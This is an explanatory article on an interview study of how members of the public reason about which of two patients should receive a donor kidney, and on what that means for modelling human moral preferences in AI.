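# Vijay Keswani and colleagues' interview study of moral reasoning in kidney allocation

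## What did the study ask, and how was it carried out?

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about which of two patients should receive the only available donor kidney. The six authors work at Duke, Carnegie Mellon, Oxford and Yale, and their paper appeared in April 2025 at CHI, an academic conference on how people use computers. To build systems whose decisions reflect human values, AI researchers often collect people's answers to moral choices and fit a simple mathematical model to them. The team wanted to know whether such a model can capture how people reach moral decisions, as well as predict which option they pick.

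A model can match a person's decisions without matching how the person reaches them. Suppose a woman gives the kidney to the patient who has waited longer, unless the two waits are within two years of each other, in which case she looks only at life expectancy. A model that adds up points for waiting time and life expectancy could agree with most of her choices, and its error would show only in cases where her cutoff and the model's sum favor different patients. Keswani and colleagues want a model to match both the decision and how it comes about (process alignment, for short). They want this for the sake of trust, because in earlier research people expected AI tools to justify moral judgments to the same extent as humans do. The match should cover how people pick out the relevant facts, form preferences about them and combine them into a judgment, but not their slips and random inconsistencies.

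### Kidney allocation in the United States

Healthy kidneys clear waste and excess fluid from the blood. Dialysis does this for patients whose kidneys have failed, in long sessions several times a week. It makes full-time work difficult and can cause infections, bone disease, anaemia and depression. The interviewers told participants that people on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average. Most patients can live longer and better with a transplant, but there are not enough donors. According to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026), about 100,000 people are on the US transplant list at any time, the vast majority waiting for a kidney. Surgeons performed just over 49,000 transplants in 2025, counting all organs.

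The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which maintains the national registry, decides the order in which patients get offers. For each donated organ, a computer produces a ranked list of possible recipients, and the offer moves down the list until a transplant team accepts it. In *How we match organs*, UNOS, the contractor that runs the matching system, lists the factors for kidneys as waiting time, immune compatibility, whether the patient was once a living donor, distance from the donor hospital, survival benefit and whether the patient is a child. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, say the kidney system ranks candidates primarily by waiting time.

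These rules sort candidates into classes with hard boundaries. The plan was to replace the classes with "continuous distribution", which gives each candidate a single points score (OPTN, 2025). That plan is on hold because the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, ordered a pause until the network had dealt with organs going to patients out of the official order, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026). HCPLive (2026) reported 4,595 out-of-sequence kidney transplants in 2024, or 22.6% of all kidney transplants from deceased donors.

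Keswani and colleagues gave their imaginary patients six features, of which only two, waiting time and expected years of life gained, roughly match factors on UNOS's list. The other four were dependents, working hours, obesity and criminal record. The interviews were about how kidneys should be allocated, and participants did not apply or evaluate the actual rules.

### From choices to weights

Preference elicitation means asking people to make choices in order to infer what they value. The usual format is the pairwise comparison, which here means choosing which of two patients should receive the one available kidney. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues used survey responses to adapt an algorithm for kidney exchange, in which patients who each have a willing but incompatible living donor trade donors.

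Keswani and colleagues began by asking 100 people online which attributes of a patient an allocation policy morally ought to consider. They kept the three most popular: age (80 mentions), health behaviour such as drinking (53) and general health (44). Dependents came fourth, with 18. They then gave each attribute two values: 30 or 70 years old, one drink a month or five a day, and either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This made eight possible patients and 28 pairs, and 289 new participants judged every pair. Participants chose the young, healthy, light-drinking patient 94% of the time that patient appeared, and the old, heavy-drinking patient with skin cancer in remission 6.4% of the time.

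To turn these 8,092 choices into numbers, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each patient a positive score and sets the probability of choosing A over B at A's score divided by the sum of the two scores. They estimated the scores once for each of the eight patients separately, and once from the three attributes through a linear model, meaning one that multiplies every feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. When the linear model supplies the logarithm of each score, the two models combine into one formula:

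log[P(A)/P(B)] = the sum, over all features, of weight × (A's value − B's value)

In an invented example, the weights are 0.1 per year of life gained and 0.5 per dependent. Patient A would gain 10 fewer years than patient B but has one more dependent, so the difference between their scores is 0.1 × (−10) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5. The odds on A are then e^(−0.5), or about 0.61 to 1, and the model predicts that people choose A about 38% of the time. To fit the model, a computer starts from people's actual choices and searches for the weights that make those choices as probable as possible. Those weights are the model's entire description of a person's values. With the example weights, one dependent always offsets five years of life gained, whether that dependent is the patient's first or fourth.

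Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm found the sets of matches that allowed the most transplants, then picked the one with the highest total score. In simulations covering five years, it matched about 62% of patient-donor pairs with or without the scores. With the scores, it matched patients of the most popular type nearly twice as often as patients of the least popular type. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the results barely changed. A model used this way needs little more than the right ranking of patients, so its success is weak evidence that it captures anyone's reasoning. Freedman and colleagues called the work a proof of concept and advised against using their weights in a real exchange.

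OPTN has also used the method in policy work. While preparing continuous distribution, it asked the public to make pairwise comparisons to learn how much each attribute should count. OPTN (2022) reported that medical urgency ranked highest and efficient placement of organs (favouring a candidate close to the donor hospital) ranked lowest.

Conitzer, Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong co-wrote both the 2020 paper and the interview study, so they are partly re-examining their own method. Keswani, Sinnott-Armstrong and Schaich Borg acknowledge funding from OpenAI and Duke. The preference models in the study are small statistical models, and none is an OpenAI product.

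### The interviews

The team recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and interviewed them online between January and July 2024. Each participant received at least $20, and more if the interview ran past 45 minutes. Earlier interview studies had covered kidney specialists and patients, but Keswani and colleagues wanted to interview lay people, with or without experience of kidney disease.

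The interviewer briefly described dialysis and the organ shortage, then asked the participant to imagine joining a hospital committee, as a community member, to design new rules for allocating kidneys. The participant could propose any system, regardless of existing regulations. The interviewer had explained at the start that the answers would help determine whether and how an AI might assist professionals with such decisions. Participants thus had AI in mind throughout, which may have influenced what they said about it at the end.

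Two open questions came next: which features of a patient should count, and which should not? The interviewer then went through any of nine features that the participant had not brought up:

- age
- life-years to be gained
- dependents, "such as young children or elderly parents"
- past behaviour, such as drinking or smoking, that might have caused the disease
- criminal record
- obesity
- years on the waiting list
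- other health complications
- weekly working hours after a transplant

Participants then made three pairwise comparisons while thinking aloud. The first was different for each person, because the interviewer took two features that the participant had called relevant and used a short program to set them against each other, with everything else equal. For example, someone who cared about dependents and waiting time might see a patient with three dependents and one year on the list next to a patient with no dependents and seven years on the list.

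Comparisons 2 and 3 were the same for everyone. Keswani and colleagues took them from a repeated survey, reported in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), in which many participants changed their answers to these scenarios from one session to another. The table gives the values of two scenarios from that survey, S2C1 and S2C2, which fit the details interviewees mentioned while deciding.

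| Feature | Comparison 2, patient A | Comparison 2, patient B | Comparison 3, patient A | Comparison 3, patient B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life expected from transplant | 25 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Dependents | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Years on waiting list | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly work hours after transplant | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight | Underweight | Obese |

If we consider only life-years and dependents, Comparison 3 is the case worked out above with invented weights. The interviews differed from the earlier survey in two ways. They added a sixth feature, the number of past serious crimes, which one participant noted was zero for both patients in Comparison 2. They also used the term "dependents" instead of Boerstler and colleagues' "elderly dependents". The change in wording matters because one participant may picture a small child and another an ageing parent,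 in which case they are weighing different things.

Hard cases suited the study's purpose, because people have little to explain when every fact favours the same patient. Participants probably also hesitated more over these cases than they would have over a random set of patients.

After participants had made their choices, the interviewer showed them five descriptions of how a person might decide: going with your gut, picking the option you would regret least, picking the one that brings most satisfaction or pride, following a series of if-then rules with cutoffs, or giving each feature a weight and then adding or comparing the weights. Participants rated how well each described their own process, from "not at all" to "perfectly", and ranked them. The if-then description represents a decision tree in plain language, and the weighting description represents a linear model. Keswani and colleagues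 later judged this part of the interview not very useful, partly because many participants confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. The interviewer finished by asking about AI in kidney allocation.

The team analysed the transcripts using reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers label passages and group the labels into themes, relying openly on their own interpretation. Two authors labelled the transcripts independently, recording both what participants had said and their own interpretation of it in light of the research question, and then discussed their differences. All the authors then discussed and refined the themes. The paper does not report how often the two authors' labels agreed, so readers have to judge the themes by the quotations.

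### The participants

Thirteen of the 20 participants were women, four were men, two were non-binary and one did not answer. Thirteen were White and six were Black. The mean age was 38 and the oldest participant was 53, so no one of retirement age took part, although patients' age was one of the study's main topics. On a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), participants averaged 2.3 on social questions and 3.2 on economic ones. Everyone who reported their education had at least some college.

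The team settled on a sample of 20 by assessing the material as it came in and stopping when they thought they had enough to evaluate how people's moral reasoning differs from computational models of it. They did not base the number on statistical grounds. Qualitative researchers often work this way, but the stopping rule depends on the researchers' own sense of having found the differences they were looking for.

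A sample of 20 people can show that a way of reasoning exists, but it gives a poor estimate of how common that reasoning is. If one person in ten reasons in a certain way, a random sample of 20 will include at least one such person about 88% of the time. But even in a random sample, a count of 10 out of 20 would be compatible with roughly 27% to 73% of the population, and these participants were volunteers from a paid research site. The counts in the paper also depend on what came up in conversation, so a participant who never mentioned a cutoff may still have used one.

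The team also could not test a model on these participants directly, because three choices are too few to estimate one person's weights for six features. Keswani and colleagues accept that comparing model designs will take many more scenarios per person. They instead collected people's own accounts of their reasoning about imaginary patients. They acknowledge that these accounts may leave out considerations that influenced a choice, and that people might reason differently if the patients were real.

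## Which facts about patients mattered, and how did people choose between them?

Almost every participant brought up patients' age unprompted, usually among the first facts they named. P5 (Keswani and colleagues number the participants P1 to P20) said younger patients have a "lot more life to live", and others thought the operation was riskier for older patients. Most participants also thought life expectancy after a transplant should count, and eight of them used age as a stand-in for it. Time on the waiting list had similar support.

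Some participants had reservations even about these facts. Five worried about discrimination against older patients, and two of them, P3 and P6, wanted a cutoff that would give lower priority only to patients much older than the rest. P3 and P20 pointed out that nobody can guarantee a patient will live the expected years, since the patient may die in an unrelated accident.

Participants disagreed more about dependents. Twelve thought they should count, because a kidney for a parent helps more people or keeps children out of foster care. P5 objected that having dependents doesn't mean a patient will look after the kidney, and others thought the criterion unfair to people without children. The paper lists P7 both among those who would count dependents and among those who objected or felt torn. Obesity mattered to ten participants because of its effect on surgery and recovery, but P10 and P18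 urged caution because poverty or an underlying condition can cause it. Six would have counted a criminal record, mostly for serious violent crimes. Opponents said that a record has no medical relevance, that it belongs to the past, or that using it would add to existing social biases.

Most participants rejected weekly working hours as a factor, either because they thought the hours were medically irrelevant or because they disliked basing kidney allocation on productivity. Three thought the hours might indicate quality of life. Almost everyone ruled out race, gender, religion and sexual orientation without being asked.

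### The same fact, read differently

Participants who agreed that waiting time should count often disagreed about why. Some saw a long wait as a sign of urgency, others saw it as a measure of how long the patient had suffered on dialysis, and a few thought that whoever had waited longest should go first. A patient who has waited eight years but is in stable health, for example, has a strong claim if the longest wait goes first but a weak one if urgency is what counts.

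Four participants (P2, P6, P7 and P18) counted waiting time only once it reached 5 to 10 years. P7 spoke of "hitting that 5 year mark". They took this range from the interviewer's figure for average survival on dialysis. If the interviewer had given a different figure, their threshold would presumably have changed too.

Participants disagreed in a similar way about past drinking and smoking. P7 was concerned with the future, and wanted to know whether a patient had such habits under control before receiving a kidney. P8 judged patients' past choices, and said that if they had been warned that their behaviour could damage their kidneys, "it should absolutely matter". A patient who ignored such a warning but has been sober for ten years would satisfy P7, but P8 might still give them lower priority.

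### Six values, and two that resist adding up

Keswani and colleagues trace these judgments to six values. The counts below are the numbers of participants listed under each value in the paper. Most participants held several values.

| Value | Participants named | Typical facts used |
|---|---|---|
| Help those who gain most from the kidney | 10 | Age, life expectancy |
| Help the most urgent cases | 8 | Waiting time |
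| Help more people through the patient | 7 | Dependents, contribution to the community |
| Favour patients likely to act responsibly | 7 | Current habits |
| Disfavour patients who acted irresponsibly | 9 | Past drinking or smoking, crimes |
| Avoid unfair treatment | 8 | Limits on the use of obesity, dependents and other facts |

The first four concern the good that a transplant would do. In principle, someone could estimate each benefit, multiply it by its probability and add up the results, as in expected utility theory. Responsible habits fit this scheme because they raise the chance that the kidney lasts.

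Blame is harder to include in a sum of benefits. Two patients might each gain 15 years and take equally good care of the kidney, though one brought on the disease by drinking. Anyone who shares P8's view will favour the other patient, even though the benefits are equal. A modeller could subtract a penalty for past drinking, but the total would then no longer be a sum of benefits.

Some people treat fairness as a constraint, so a fact like obesity may not count if the patient could not help it, however well it predicts the outcome. P1, P4 and P5 are more flexible and would give questionable features a low weight or keep them for breaking ties. Keswani and colleagues note that some philosophers think a utility function can account for blame and fairness, and that others have shown how hard this is.

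### From a list of facts to a decision

The participants' explanations suggest a rough sequence of steps, though some people skipped steps. People first set aside whatever they thought irrelevant, and for most this included working hours. Seven then dropped or played down features they cared about because the two patients differed too little on them. P18, for example, considered waiting time relevant but disregarded a two-year gap.

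Some also set a threshold, a cutoff beyond which differences in a feature stopped mattering. P3, P9 and P18 considered only whether a patient had any dependents. P18 said the suffering is "enormous in both situations", whether one child or two lose a parent. Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear readings, in which equal changes in a feature do not count equally.

For some people, the importance of one feature depended on another (a feature interaction). P2 and P11 said that having child dependents matters only if the children are young, or if the patient is young, which they took as a sign of young children.

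Participants ranked the remaining facts. P4 put years of life first and would consider dependents "only if the first factor is close". P3 ranked less strictly, saying that waiting time mattered but that someone with one year to live should still go ahead of someone who had waited ten years and needed the kidney less.

The paper describes two common ways participants chose between patients when the remaining features supported different choices. Eight participants based their choice on a single prominent feature, and four gave each patient points.

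Both methods resemble heuristics, decision shortcuts that ignore some of the information. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025), Cousins, Keswani and colleagues link the points method to tallying, in which a person counts how many features favour each option and chooses the option with the higher count. A pure tally ignores how large each difference is and how much each feature matters.

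Deciding on one feature is similar to elimination by aspects, a theory of choice that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1972. In this theory, a person picks a feature, discards every option that falls short on it, and repeats the process until one option is left. More important features are more likely to be picked first. With only two patients, the person decides at the first feature on which just one of them falls short. P4's version differs because P4 considers the features in a fixed order and moves to the next one when the patients are nearly tied.

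A rule like P4's can produce circular choices. Suppose a person treats gaps of up to three years of life as close, a cutoff invented here for illustration. Patient X would gain 10 years and has two dependents, Y would gain 13 and has one, and Z would gain 16 and has none. The person would choose X over Y and Y over Z because of dependents, but Z over X because of years of life. No scheme that gives each patient one fixed score can reproduce all three choices. We can't tell from the interviews whether P4 would choose this way, because no participant saw three patients in all possible pairs.

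### The two comparisons that everyone saw

In Comparison 2, years of life, dependents and weight favour patient A, while waiting time (seven years to A's five) and working hours favour patient B. Fourteen of the 20 participants chose A.

P4 decided quickly. P4 dismissed working hours and waiting time, and saw that dependents, years of life and weight all favoured patient A. P15 gave A three points for those same features and B two for working hours and waiting time. P15 also said that dependents and years of life mattered more, though a simple count would have given the same answer. P18 treated one dependent and two as equivalent and judged the two-year difference in waiting too small to matter, which left years of life to decide between the patients.

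All three chose patient A, so a record of their choices alone would not distinguish them. Their choices might differ for another pair of patients. If A had waited only one year, P4, who was "not even gonna look at" waiting time, would presumably still choose A, while P18 would have a six-year gap to consider.

Comparison 3 was harder because patient B would gain 20 years of life and patient A would gain 10, but A had waited longer and only A had a dependent. Twelve participants chose A.

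P5 found this "really difficult" and, in "a spot of indecisiveness", chose B based on years of life. P13 felt that the positives and negatives cancelled out and chose A, who had waited longest. Both relied on one prominent feature but made opposite choices, so knowing that a person uses this kind of rule doesn't help much in predicting their choice unless we also know which feature they will use.

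P14 chose A for a different reason. P14 reasoned that ten more years could mean leaving behind a young adult instead of a child. On this reasoning, ten years is enough, so B's extra decade matters much less. The argument also assumes that the dependent is a child, which the description did not specify. P14 was uneasy about the choice and said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

P15's points method produced a tie here, so P15 decided by the most important feature instead. The tie probably arose because dependents and waiting time favour A, years of life and working hours favour B, and a person might well give neither patient a point for being underweight or obese.

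These results are close to those of the larger survey from which the team took the two scenarios. In that survey, Boerstler and colleagues found that 63.2% of answers favoured A in the first scenario and 52.9% in the second. The interview figures were 70% and 60%, and in a group of 20, each difference amounts to fewer than two people.

One of the paper's examples of a feature interaction is less convincing than the others. The interviewer asked P17 whether waiting time mattered more in Comparison 3 than in Comparison 2. P17 said yes, because the patients were now closer in dependents and expected years of life. But in the survey, the gap in dependents is one in both comparisons, and the gap in years of life doubles from five to ten. Working hours differ by 20 in both, and the patients' weights are further apart in Comparison 3. P17 may have misremembered the earlier pair or been looking for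 a reason to give. It is sensible to think that a lesser feature gains importance when the major ones are nearly equal, and this matches what P4 said, but P17's choice is poor evidence for it.

### "Priority weights" without numbers

Participants rated five descriptions of decision-making. Most picked the one about priority weights as closest to their own method, and if-then rules came second. At first glance, this favours the linear model.

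However, the wording was much broader than that, since it described giving each feature a priority weight and then trying to "add and/or compare the weights". Someone who finds the heaviest feature and ignores the rest is also comparing weights, so P5 and P15 could both have thought it described them.

When the interviewer asked about the weights, people could rank them but could not give precise values. P7 weighed the chance of a successful transplant "more heavily than other factors" and gave dependents a lower weight. A ranking like this often isn't enough to determine a choice. If only years of life and dependents counted in Comparison 3, a person adding up weights would choose A if one dependent was worth more than ten years of life, and B if it was worth less. We can't work out which they would choose just from knowing that they rank life expectancy above dependents.

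### Can people report how they decide?

These findings rest on people's accounts of their own thinking, which the team accepts may be incomplete. Psychologists have argued for decades about how far to trust such accounts. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. They argued that when people are asked for reasons, they work out what would plausibly cause such a judgment and report that.

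In one experiment they describe, women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers had varied five facts, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how each fact had affected their ratings. For intelligence, their reports closely matched the real effects, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). For how much they liked her, the correlation was −0.31, and for her sympathy and flexibility it was close to zero. Other people, who had only heard the facts in summary, guessed the effects about as well as the readers had reported them, so an accurate report is not evidence of insight into one's own mind.

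Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report the influences on their judgments accurately when those influences are noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible candidates. The features in the kidney comparisons were noticeable and plausible, since they were on the screen and are obvious reasons for choosing a patient. But there were many plausible candidates, because every feature on the screen could pass as a good reason whether or not it had any effect. Some influences would also be hard for anyone to notice. Nisbett and Wilson mention that the position of stockings on a table affected how people judged them, although knit and weave seemed the natural explanation. Similarly, an interviewee could lean towards the patient on the left and sincerely give dependents as the reason.

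More recent evidence is more favorable to self-reports. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered and which shortcuts they had used. The researchers fitted models to the choices and compared the results with the reports.

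People knew well how much weight they gave each factor. The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Decision scientists asked to predict the result for homes had expected 0.44. People were worse at naming their method. For homes, 35% and 36% got it entirely right, and for films 47% did, where guessing would have given about 17%.

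Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. They showed each participant's choices to an outside observer and paid the observer to work out how that person had decided. The participants still gave more accurate accounts of their own decisions than the observers did, which suggests that the participants knew something the observers could not infer.

These experiments also support the claim that shortcuts are common. A full weighted sum best described the choices of only 40% of participants. About half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute, compared with only 15% of those choosing films.

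This gives fair reason to believe P4's statement that years of life come first. Claims about the exact rule, such as whether a person really adds points or stops at one feature, are more doubtful, because more than half of the participants in Morris and colleagues' experiments were wrong about some part of their method. Thinking aloud should help, since people speak while they are deciding and have less to reconstruct from memory. It no longer helps when the interviewer asks for an explanation afterwards, as happened with P17.

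Choosing a home is also not a moral decision. Morris and colleagues warn that in social choices people may not want to know about their biases, or to reveal them. A participant who was put off by a patient's obesity had an obvious motive to talk about something else. Morris and colleagues' models also left out interactions between attributes, so their experiments didn't test whether people like P2 and P11 describe such interactions correctly.

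Researchers can avoid relying on what people say by fitting a model to many choices from one person. Cousins and colleagues did this for a participant in Boerstler and colleagues' survey. In the fitted model, having one dependent instead of none mattered much more than having two instead of one. This is nearly how P18 described treating dependents, as a yes-or-no question. Years of life counted only when the patient had no dependents. But the model predicted 78% of this person's remaining choices, and a standard model with fixed weights predicted 76%. That difference was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

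## How sure were people of their judgments, and what did they want from AI?

Fitting a model to dozens of one person's choices makes sense only if the person makes them all in much the same way. Some participants changed their approach within a single interview.

Four of the 20 participants (P8, P9, P11 and P13) reversed their view on whether a feature should count while they were explaining their reasoning. P8 and P11 changed their minds about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. In Comparison 2, where patient B would be able to work 30 hours a week and patient A only 10, P13 got stuck on the hours, "even though I said that shouldn't matter", and now took them as a sign that B would have a better quality of life.

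P13's apparent reversal may reflect a new idea of what working hours measure rather than a change in values. Some of those who rejected working hours disliked rewarding productivity, and a person can keep that objection while caring how well a patient will live. P13 may have thought only of productivity when the question was abstract, then seen working hours as a sign of how well a patient would live when considering someone who could work only ten hours. A model fitted to P13's choices would show a new weight on working hours in either case.

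Keswani and colleagues also count six participants as uncertain. Of the six their results name, P12, P14, P16 and P17 wanted more information about the patients and said it might change their judgment. P12 tried to give the patients points and got stuck when the totals were equal. The researchers could not find a clear strategy that P7 or P8 used consistently across comparisons, so the uncertainty in those two cases is partly the researchers' own. P8 also changed a view, so in total nine of the 20 participants changed a view, wanted to know more or reasoned in a way the team could not follow.

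Missing information can make answers inconsistent even when a person's values are steady. P14's choice of patient A in Comparison 3 depended on picturing A's dependent as a child. If P14 pictured an elderly parent on another day, they might choose patient B without any change in their values.

### Still forming a view, or just wavering?

Keswani and colleagues think some participants were still forming their preferences as they talked. Psychologists call this preference construction, in which a person facing an unfamiliar choice works out an answer from the considerations that come to mind. Few people have ever had to rank kidney patients, so the participants are unlikely to have all arrived with a settled policy. If this is right, one fixed model may not fit the same person at the start and the end of an interview. The team suggests adding discussion to surveys, provided that it brings people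 closer to the view they finally hold.

The interviews fit other explanations too. P8 and P11 changed their minds when the interviewer asked for reasons, possibly because a researcher's "why?" can sound like doubt. Outside opinion can shift kidney judgments. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues had participants answer 14 questions and then gave them a random assessment of their morality before they judged any kidney patients. When an "AI" told people they would care more about life expectancy, they went on to favour patients with higher life expectancy. Assessments from "expert psychologists" had a stronger effect. A neutral question is much weaker pressure than a false assessment of someone's morality, but the interviewers were university researchers, and participants may have read more into their questions than they intended.

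The changes may also have been momentary hesitation. The team interviewed each participant only once, so it can't know whether P13 still counted working hours the next day. The team accepts that it may not have learned enough about P7's and P8's strategies.

### Asking the same question again

Repeated surveys can at least measure how much people waver. Boerstler and colleagues, whose survey supplied Comparisons 2 and 3, had people judge 60 pairs of patients per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The team ran two such studies and analysed 19 people in the first and 52 in the second, excluding anyone who gave fewer than 300 answers.

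Their measure, response stability, is the share of times a person gives their most frequent answer to the same pair. It cannot fall below 50%. In the second study, each repeated pair appeared up to 20 times, and someone answering by coin toss would score about 59% on average.

Average stability was 85.8% and 86.4% on the two pairs that the interviews reused, and at least 99% on three easy pairs. In one easy pair, patient A would gain 20 years of life and had two dependents, while patient B would gain five years and had no dependents. Only five of the 52 people answered all six pairs the same way every time.

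About one answer in seven on the interview pairs went against the person's usual choice. If the 20 interviewees were as inconsistent, about three of them chose differently than they usually would in each comparison, which could affect a result as close as 12 to 8.

Carelessness explains little of this instability. Participants in the second study saw a confirmation window after each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time on any repeated pair. They also took longer when they gave an answer that was unusual for them. For the pair used in Comparison 3, they averaged 13.7 seconds on those answers and 9.1 seconds on their usual ones. The number of facts to compare doesn't explain the instability on its own either, because the patients in the easy pair described above also differed on all five features. Answers were less stable when the two patients had similar scores under the weights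 that the researchers had fitted to a person's choices. Across the hard pairs, the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.54.

Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person who sees two patients as tied can pick a different one each day without changing strategy. The survey had no "neither" option, so it would have recorded this indifference as instability. People do express indecision about kidney patients when they can, but Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Gets the Kidney?* that large language models rarely did, even when they could choose to flip a coin.

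More wavering on hard cases is no evidence that people are rethinking their values, because random error would produce the same pattern. The Bradley-Terry model implies that choices are least predictable when scores are close. In a simplified version of Comparison 3, the invented weights used earlier gave patient A a 38% chance of being chosen. If we apply that figure to one person answering repeatedly, that person goes against their usual choice 38% of the time, even though their weights never change.

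Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models picked the same patient. In the second study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs. Models of two different people, each fitted to all of that person's sessions, agreed on 73.4%. Part of the disagreement between a person's own sessions comes from the method. When the researchers simulated people who followed fixed rules perfectly, the session models still agreed only 88.6% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to estimate a model precisely. Models fitted to all of a person's sessions have less of this error, so a like-for-like comparison would probably show a wider gap.

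### Four groups of participants

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) used a larger survey to investigate what kind of change was occurring. They recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions of 60 pairs each. They analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, a group that may be more conscientious than most. Patients now had eight features, including past drinking and the chance of rejecting the kidney. One of the harder repeated pairs compared an obese patient with no children, no criminal record and no drinking habit with a patient of normal weight who had three children, two convictions for violent crimes and one drink a day.

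Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average. The researchers also measured model stability, meaning how far models fitted to two of a person's sessions make the same predictions, after allowing for agreement by luck:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the result is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

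The researchers then split participants near the middle on each measure, so "stable" here means more stable than the typical participant.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | People | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features at first, and on fewer later |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features, then narrowed down |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
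| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, and their importance kept shifting |

Instability made people harder to predict. The researchers trained a small neural network for each person on 80% of their answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group in the bottom row than for the group in the top row. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on answers pooled from all participants. The difference between the two groups was then only 5 percentage points, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

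Some of this extra error is unavoidable, because no model can predict random answers. But for the least stable group, models trained on the first, third or fourth session did worse the further ahead they had to predict. Purely random answers would be equally hard to predict at any point, so the way these people decided was probably changing over time. Across all participants, models from sessions further apart also agreed less, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

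### Which answer should an AI follow?

Drift in people's judgments can have good or bad causes. Suppose a woman considers five features in her first session but little besides years of life in her last, after judging almost 300 pairs. She may be tired and using the quickest rule, or she may have learned through practice that years of life are what she cares about. Her choices would be the same either way, but an AI should learn from her early sessions if she is tired and from her late ones if she has made up her mind. Keswani and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as records of their choices.

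One result in the extended version of *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) slightly favours fatigue as an explanation. People who finished all five sessions rated how strongly each feature had influenced them. These ratings differed most from the fitted models in the two groups with stable answers, who used few features but still reported that many mattered. If they had decided the other features were irrelevant, they would presumably have rated them lower. The evidence is thin, because the difference between groups was of borderline statistical significance and there was no clear difference when people ranked the features instead.

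An AI could follow whatever a person would endorse later. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a test of this sort, in which an outcome is acceptable only if the person still supports it when looking back from a chosen end point. This would let P13 correct a first impression, but if the end point came when a person was tired, it would favour their last answers over their careful early ones. The paper mentions requiring support over a longer period as an alternative.

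It seems better to ask what caused the change. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) use kidney allocation as a test case for moral judgments that go wrong through ignorance, confusion or bias. By that standard, an AI should follow P13's second view, because P13 had noticed something relevant about working hours. It should ignore a change made out of boredom or to please an interviewer.

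To apply this standard, researchers have to go back to the person, show them both answers and ask which one they stand by and why. Keswani and colleagues suggest something close to this for people who keep weighing many features, which is to use their current preferences but point out their inconsistencies to them. Feedback can shift people's judgments, and people can invent reasons after the fact, but this method is still better than assuming that the latest answer, or the average one, is what the person believes. If someone still can't choose, the system should record a tie and break it by a rule that the public can inspect, because the outcome matters to both patients even if the person deciding is indifferent.

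Chatbot developers have the same difficulty with the human ratings they use for training. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that, in widely used collections of these ratings, the typical rater often scores similar responses quite differently. Some researchers respond by discarding close calls. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. Their "slightly better" judgments were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. Discarding close calls between kidney patients would lose the most useful cases, because only close calls show how much waiting time a person would trade for a year of life.

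### What participants wanted from AI

At the end of each interview, the interviewer asked whether an AI would be helpful "in any way" with such decisions. Thirteen of the 20 participants saw a use for it and 17 urged caution, so at least ten did both. The broad wording made it easy to say yes. Participants also knew from the start that the study concerned AI assistance, and some may have favored the idea out of politeness. Keswani and colleagues note that people who take part in online interviews may be more receptive to technology than others. The interviews took place in the first half of 2024, when AI systems were far less capable than they are now.

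Many of the suggested uses for AI were modest. Six people thought it could filter patients by criteria set in advance, and two thought it could carry out a strategy that human experts had chosen. P12, P14 and P16 worried about their own biases, such as a parent's sympathy for patients with children, and imagined that an AI would be more objective. These three had also wanted more information before deciding, and it makes sense that people who doubt their own judgment would want a more reliable one to draw on. But a model trained on their choices would reproduce those biases.

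P3 wanted a computer to do "the cold math" so that they could follow its answer and "not have to feel regret or guilt about it", as long as someone had programmed it to weigh the criteria fairly. P10 feared this coldness and said it would be "the scariest" if AI lost the human element and no longer accounted for the value of a person's life.

It would be hard to satisfy both P3 and P10. Six participants wanted a human to make the final decision, which would help with P10's worry but leave that person with the guilt. P3 was not one of the six, but did want human oversight and worried about bias against marginalised groups.

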